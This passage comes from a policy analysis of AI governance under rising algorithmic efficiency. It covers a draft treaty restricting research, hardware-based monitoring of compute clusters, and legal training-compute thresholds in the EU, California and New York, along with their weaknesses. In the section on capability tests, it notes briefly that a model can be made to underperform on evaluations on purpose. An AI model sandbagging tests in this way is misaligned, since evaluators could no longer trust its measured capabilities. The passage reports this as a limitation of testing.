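Efficiency gains would upset this balance. If the compute needed to reach a given capability fell threefold each year, the limit on unmonitored clusters would have to drop from 16 H100s to about 5 after one year and fewer than 2 after two years. Otherwise, these clusters could train more capable models than the treaty was meant to allow. But Scher and colleagues expect that clusters of fewer than 100 chips may already be quite difficult to find.

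They also want to be able to continue the halt for decades. If efficiency improves threefold a year, a capability that once took 10^24 FLOP would take 1.7 × 10^19 after ten years, or about five hours on one H100. At 1.6-fold a year, it would still take 9 × 10^21 FLOP, or almost a week on all 16 chips. The case for going beyond limits on hardware depends heavily on which rate is right.

The treaty would therefore also restrict research on distributed training, better AI chips, and methods that make general-purpose models much more capable or greatly reduce the compute they need. Where the treaty prohibits a line of research outright, the restrictions would also apply to funding, publishing and teaching it. Work on specific applications such as medical diagnosis would remain legal. Much of the work described in earlier sections, including new optimizers and mixture-of-experts designs, would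 probably need monitoring or become illegal.

Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to such research. American and Chinese officials could interview these people, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organizations. The draft cites as a precedent the 1946 American law that made information about nuclear weapons secret by default. It is still unresolved whether that law can constitutionally cover information that private citizens produce.

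The drafters acknowledge that the treaty has large drawbacks. They call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea." The treaty would also delay or forgo some benefits of AI, impose costs on industry, end the American lead and risk exposing secrets to inspectors. Governments could abuse their new powers, though the drafters consider a handful of people controlling superintelligence a greater danger. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists similar drawbacks of any halt: it is difficult to implement, delays the benefits of AI, and is not a complete strategy.

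These drawbacks are hard to justify without a serious risk of catastrophe. The drafters argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify them. Someone who thinks the risk is tiny has little reason to accept a ban on research, however fast algorithms improve.

A narrower objection is that the danger is real but may not require a research ban. Forethought argues that if most gains depend on scale, a cap on training compute already holds back much of algorithmic progress, so banning and monitoring research becomes less necessary. Scher and colleagues also worry about sudden jumps, and cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. This is a weak example because the transformer's advantage is smaller in the small runs that a cap would still allow. Their other worry, that an entirely different kind of AI could need far less compute, is harder to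 dismiss, and past rates of progress are little help in judging it.

According to *The Closing Window*, the restrictions could also fail if researchers moved to countries that refuse to cooperate, or if governments kept inspectors out of classified programs. If AI systems could do the research themselves, tracking human researchers would achieve far less. Barnett still expects that governments would need some restrictions on research to restrain AI for more than a few months.

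The paper's immediate recommendations are milder. Governments should find out where existing chips are, keep the chip supply chain concentrated, develop ways to monitor chips, track AI capabilities and pursue diplomacy, especially between the United States and China. Barnett advises them to start early because no one can tell in advance when it will be too late.

### Monitoring smaller clusters

Monitoring has to distinguish training from the ordinary use of finished models. Scher and Thiergart consider limits on data links especially promising. A group of 128 chips, for example, could have fast links within the group but very slow ones to the outside. Generated text takes up only a few bytes per token, so people could still use a model through a slow link.

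Training a model across several groups of chips normally requires the groups to exchange gradients at every step. For a 70-billion-parameter model in 16-bit numbers, one set of gradients is 140 gigabytes. Sending it takes 45 seconds at 25 gigabits per second, the speed above which the draft treaty counts linked chips as a single cluster. Training methods that communicate less would reduce this delay and weaken the safeguard it provides.

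Scher and Thiergart think governments may have to monitor even relatively small data centers, partly because of advances in distributed training. They also found in 2024 that the vast majority of the verification methods they reviewed would need years of development.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, would build the monitoring into the hardware. An additional, tamper-protected processor would check what each AI chip does and could enforce agreed rules. They accept that some people would still have small amounts of unregistered compute, but think this probably wouldn't stop the system from governing the most powerful models, which they consider the most likely source of international security risks. The same gap would undermine the draft treaty before long, because the treaty is meant to keep a fixed level of capability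 out of everyone's reach.

### Limits that follow the frontier

Because of the performance effect, the largest developers are likely to reach new dangerous capabilities first. Heim and Pilz conclude in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities* that overseeing these developers can address the most severe risks, "at least for a time." On this view, hardware-based oversight can still work as compute requirements fall, because a regulator can raise its limit as the largest training runs grow and exempt smaller developers.

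This approach gives up control over older capabilities. If the compute limit rises fivefold a year and training methods become three times as efficient, the strongest model anyone can train without oversight improves each year as much as it would from a 15-fold increase in compute with unchanged methods. With a constant limit, the equivalent increase is threefold. To stop unsupervised models from improving, the regulator would have to cut the limit to a third of its previous level every year and supervise more and more developers.

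Heim and Pilz therefore stress the period between a capability's first appearance and its spread. Leading companies would warn governments about what their models can do, and governments would use the time to prepare, for instance by screening orders for synthetic DNA. For a group with a thousandth of the leader's compute, the period lasts 6.3 years if the compute required for the capability falls threefold a year, 3 years if it falls tenfold and 1.7 years if it falls 60-fold. If the leader publishes the model's weights, there is no such period.

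Some dangers may have no adequate defense, even with ample time to prepare. Pilz and colleagues say that governments may then have to limit the spread of the capability, or developers may have to pause. If the largest developers paused for long, the access effect would still enable a growing number of other actors to train the models that the leaders had decided not to build. Preventing that might take global coordination and strict oversight of compute, and the researchers doubt that even these measures would give full control.

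## Compute thresholds in law

Current laws on training compute are milder than the treaty in the previous section. They don't ban any training runs, but they require a developer whose model exceeds a set number of training FLOP to notify a regulator, test the model or publish safety plans. Lawmakers chose these thresholds between 2023 and 2025. Since then, the largest training runs have far exceeded them, and better methods have allowed smaller runs to achieve similar capabilities.

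### The numbers and their status

| Law | Threshold (FLOP) | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | In force, with full enforcement powers since August 2, 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26, with extra duties for developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | In force since January 1, 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26, for developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Signed in December 2025, due to take effect on January 1, 2027 |
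| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Revoked on January 20, 2025 |

The EU has two training compute thresholds. Above 10^23 FLOP, a model that generates text, images or video normally counts as "general-purpose", which brings documentation and copyright duties. Above 10^25 FLOP, the law presumes that the model has "high impact capabilities" and poses systemic risk. According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), the developer then has to notify the European Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

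These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their market access and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

A developer whose model is above the threshold may rebut the presumption by showing that the model's capabilities do not pose a systemic risk (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). The Commission may also designate a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel.

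The Commission can change the 10^25 threshold without new legislation. The European Commission's *Article 51* requires it to do so when necessary and lists "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency" as reasons. MLex's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* reported that the Commission would brief governments on an update in September 2025. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission had not committed to an update by April 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended other parts of the Act in July 2026 but left the threshold unchanged.

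The US executive order of October 2023 required developers to tell the government about planned training runs above its thresholds, report how they protected the model's weights, and share the results of safety tests. It also covered computing clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second, roughly the peak 16-bit throughput of 100,000 H100s. President Trump revoked the order when he returned to office.

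California's legislature passed an earlier bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The bill's final definition required both 10^26 operations and a compute cost above $100 million (Pistillo et al.). SB 53, which Newsom signed in 2025, kept the 10^26 threshold and dropped the cost test. Its count includes operations used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. All developers above the threshold have to publish a report on each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. Those with over $500 million in revenue also have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A state agency will recommend updates to the definitions every year, but only the legislature can make them.

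New York's RAISE Act was originally closer to SB 1047, with thresholds of 10^26 operations and $100 million in cost. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on condition that it be amended to follow California's law closely, but with a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents. The bill the legislature first passed also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute. A simple FLOP count could miss these models, even if it included the compute used to make synthetic data. Generating 4 billion tokens of training text with a 400-billion-parameter model takes about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, which would add almost nothing to the student model's total.

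### What a threshold is for

Heim and Koessler defend training compute as a first filter for choosing which models to examine more closely, not as a measure of danger. Compute correlates with loss, loss with capabilities, and capabilities with risk, but each correlation is loose, so they call compute "a very crude proxy for risk."

Its advantages are practical. Developers know the figure early, when precautions such as better security are still useful, and a cloud company can check it from records of chip use without seeing the model's design. It also tracks cost. Heim and Koessler put the cost of a run at the EU threshold at about $7 million. (With the 40% utilization assumed in earlier sections, it would be nearly twice that.)

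Because a compute threshold is a crude filter, it should trigger only light duties, such as notification and testing, and the test results should determine which safeguards a developer needs. EU law similarly requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks they create, whether or not they have done any harm, because their size makes an assessment worthwhile.

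This defense works better when the filter flags a harmless model than when it misses a dangerous one. The developer of a flagged model loses some time and money and can contest the classification, but nobody may examine a missed model until it has caused harm. The Commission's power to designate smaller models helps only after someone has noticed what they can do.

### Efficiency, definitions and incentives

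In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) argues that the relationship between compute and risk changes too quickly for any fixed threshold to track. On a public leaderboard of open models, the best score among models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from 39% to 77% in about two years. Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed BLOOM, with 176 billion.

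These comparisons are based on parameter counts, so they overstate how much training compute the newer models saved. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, for example, takes 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, which is more than Chinchilla took, even though Chinchilla has almost nine times as many parameters.

Hooker also objects that laws do not define precisely enough what to count. For a mixture-of-experts model, a regulator could count only the experts that each token passes through or all of them, and Hooker recommends all. Counting only the 37 billion parameters active for each token in DeepSeek-V3 gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU threshold, while counting all 671 billion gives 6 × 10^25, six times the threshold. But the larger figure includes operations that the chips never performed, which is hard to reconcile with a law about the computation used for training.

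Researchers and lawmakers also differ on which stages of training to count. Heim and Koessler would count only the main run, since later training usually adds about 1% and developers repeat it for many versions of a model. A recital in the EU Act includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research service, would by default count all computation that directly contributes to changing the model's parameters. The choice matters more as developers use more compute for reinforcement learning. Under any definition, regulators depend on figures that developers report. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found no independent technical check on these figures in the EU, the United States or Britain.

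In *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* (Hyperdimensional, 2024), the American policy researcher Dean Ball objects that thresholds give developers another reason to use less compute, which they already want to do because it is a cost. Banks, by contrast, generally want to grow even though American law imposes stricter rules on larger ones.

Heim and Koessler reply that a developer who cuts compute without improving its methods also gets a less capable model. The reduction in capability depends on how far the planned run exceeds the threshold. Under the scaling law of Kaplan and colleagues, going from 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP down to 10^25 raises the model's loss by about 0.9%, a small sacrifice for avoiding regulation. Going from 10^26 to 10^25 raises it by about 12%. The incentive to stay below the threshold should therefore mainly affect developers just above it and have little effect on the largest.

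### Computation at the time of use

A developer can also improve a finished model's results without adding to its training FLOP, by using more computation (often called inference compute) when the model answers. The model can write a long chain of reasoning first, or produce many answers from which a program picks the best.

Generating answers takes very little compute compared with training. At 2 FLOP per parameter per token, a 70-billion-parameter model uses 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP to generate 1,000 answers of 10,000 tokens each. One H100 could do that in about an hour at 40% utilization. This compute is about a seven-millionth of the EU threshold, so simply adding it to the training total would barely change it.

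Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, compared the EU Act, the revoked American order and Britain's emerging code, and found that none imposes duties based on inference compute. Ansari suggests that a capability requiring 10^26 FLOP of training when the model answers directly might require only 10^24 when it can reason longer or try repeatedly, though this hundredfold reduction is an illustrative figure rather than a measured one.

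When Heim and Koessler wrote in 2024, the best estimates were that improvements made after the main training run were equivalent to using 5 to 20 times as much training compute. They suggested setting thresholds about ten times lower to allow for future improvements, and did not expect such methods to let a model skip several generations. The first reasoning models appeared soon afterwards, and their gain, equivalent to roughly ten times as much training compute, would have used up that whole margin on some tests.

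Ball (2025) says in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that many thresholds failed to capture reasoning models that were plainly at the frontier. This criticism probably fits the 10^26 threshold better than the EU's 10^25 threshold. In July 2024, two months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, no developer had officially reported a model above 10^26, but several models were already above 10^25.

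Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argues in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that extra inference compute could make models below a threshold as capable as those above it. But performance eventually levels off, and a GPT-4-level model might not be able to use most of a 100,000-fold increase in inference compute.

One possible fix is to combine training and inference compute in a single measure. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes a weighted sum of their logarithms. With equal weights, a model with a tenth of the training compute would get the same score if it used ten times as much compute per answer. But as Ord points out, such a threshold depends on how people use a model as well as on the model itself. The same model could be below the threshold for one customer and above it for another, and the developer could not know its status before release.

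Ord also considers keeping the 10^26 threshold for all models and adding a lower training threshold for some. The lower threshold would need a further condition, such as the model being trained to reason at length, or it would replace the higher one. So many leading models now reason at length that this condition might exclude few of them.

Regulators could instead monitor how people use models. Ansari rated 20 ways of doing so and found that 15 already have a technical basis in commercial products. None was adequate against a government that runs the model itself and wants to hide what it is doing. Ansari also assumed that a large company hosts the model, so the ratings don't cover people who run downloaded models on their own hardware.

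### What the EU threshold catches and misses

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was trained with almost four times the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP, so it is presumed to pose a systemic risk. DeepSeek-V3 came out five months later and outperformed it in DeepSeek's own tests, but the presumption does not apply to V3 because its training compute was a third of the threshold. DeepSeek was short of chips, so V3's low compute is not evidence that developers train smaller models to avoid regulation. DeepSeek's V3.2-Exp was still well below the threshold in September 2025.

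Some efficient models still exceed compute thresholds. GPT-5 matched Grok 4 with about a fifth of the training compute, but both almost certainly used far more than 10^25 FLOP. The developers a fixed threshold misses are mostly those who reproduce an existing capability with little compute.

The main reply to critics of compute thresholds is that new dangers should appear first in the models trained with the most compute. Heim and Pilz make this argument, as does Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*. DeepSeek-V3 is consistent with it, having only matched American models that were several months old. A threshold can help regulators spot a new capability early, even if it later fails to identify everyone who has it.

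Meanwhile the number of models above the line keeps growing:

| Date | Models above 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|
| July 2024 | One officially reported and perhaps a handful of others |
| June 2025 | More than 30 identified by Epoch AI |
| End of 2028 | 165 (median forecast) |

The forecast comes from *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), which also projects 81 models above 10^26 by then. If growth between the last two rows is a steady percentage, the number would be about 60 at the end of 2026. This is only an interpolation, but it agrees with Bertuzzi's report in April that tens of models would pass the threshold within months. Some of these models may not be available in the EU.

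The largest training runs now use around 5 × 10^26 FLOP, 50 times the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Erben and colleagues recommend using thresholds to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models. The EU's threshold already covers more models than that, but DeepSeek-V3 falls below it.

### What each repair would cost

Lowering the threshold would keep it in step with algorithmic progress but bring more and more small developers under supervision. To include V3, the EU would have had to set the threshold below 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. According to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above 10^23 FLOP, and another 126 that might be, before the EU's rules began to apply in August 2025. Lowering the systemic-risk threshold to 10^23 FLOP would require full risk assessments for hundreds of models, many of them harmless.

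Heim and Koessler acknowledge that better efficiency can also be a reason to raise the threshold, since more developers can then afford to train capable models and supervising them all becomes expensive. Whether the threshold should rise or fall depends on the law's purpose. The EU AI Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed" those of the most advanced models, which suggests a threshold that rises as those models improve.

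A regulator could tie the threshold to the frontier in several ways. According to Ansari's paper on hardware, Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU's threshold to 10^26 and reviewing it periodically. Heim and Koessler mention automatically setting the threshold at a tenth of the largest training run, which would now be about 5 × 10^25. Hooker proposes that regulators examine the top 5 to 10% of each year's models, ranked by an index of several risk measures. This would give regulators a predictable workload and ensure that they examine some current models every year.

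A moving threshold is harder to comply with. A developer would need to know how much compute its competitors used, which many of them keep secret. A percentile also depends on which models the regulator counts. If developers released twice as many minor variants, the top 5% would contain twice as many models, although the danger might be no greater. V3 would have fallen even further below a higher compute threshold. Ball adds in his newsletter that a threshold at the frontier covers mainly the large companies that already test their models extensively.

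Capability tests measure what regulators care about more directly than training compute does, and they could catch a model like V3 however little compute it used. But they require a model to test, so they come too late for precautions during training. Evaluators can rarely prove that a model lacks an ability, and small differences in a test's wording change the results. Developers can choose favorable tests or make a model underperform on purpose. Someone also has to decide which of the many small models to test, a choice the compute filter was meant to make.

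Effective compute, which multiplies actual training compute by the gain from better methods, would combine the two approaches. Heim and Koessler advise against using it in regulation for now, because researchers have not agreed on which performance measure to use and publishing the figure beside actual compute would reveal how good a company's methods are. The disagreements described in earlier sections about the rate of algorithmic progress suggest that a regulator and a developer could easily calculate figures for the same model that differ by a factor of several.

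Cost is easier to measure, but as chips improve, larger training runs can fall below a cost threshold. At 40% utilization and $2 per chip-hour, a training run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the compute available per dollar doubles every 2.1 years. At that rate, the same run would cost less than $100 million after about a year and no longer meet the cost threshold in SB 1047.

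In 2025, Ball proposed regulating companies instead of models. Companies are stable legal entities, but they update their models almost weekly, so it is often unclear when a new model begins. Supervision could then cover all of a company's models, including those it uses only internally, as well as its security and research practices. Ball would make this voluntary, and developers certified by private bodies would gain protection from some lawsuits over misuse by customers.

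Regulating by company size misses capable developers that are still small. A new laboratory with billions in investment but few customers would fall below California's $500 million revenue threshold. It would not have to publish a risk framework even if it trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, because the state requires one only from developers above both thresholds, which keeps the burden on small companies low. In the EU, by contrast, either the FLOP count or a decision by the Commission is enough to bring a model under the stricter rules. A decision could cover an efficient model like V3, but the Commission would have to find and assess each such model itself.
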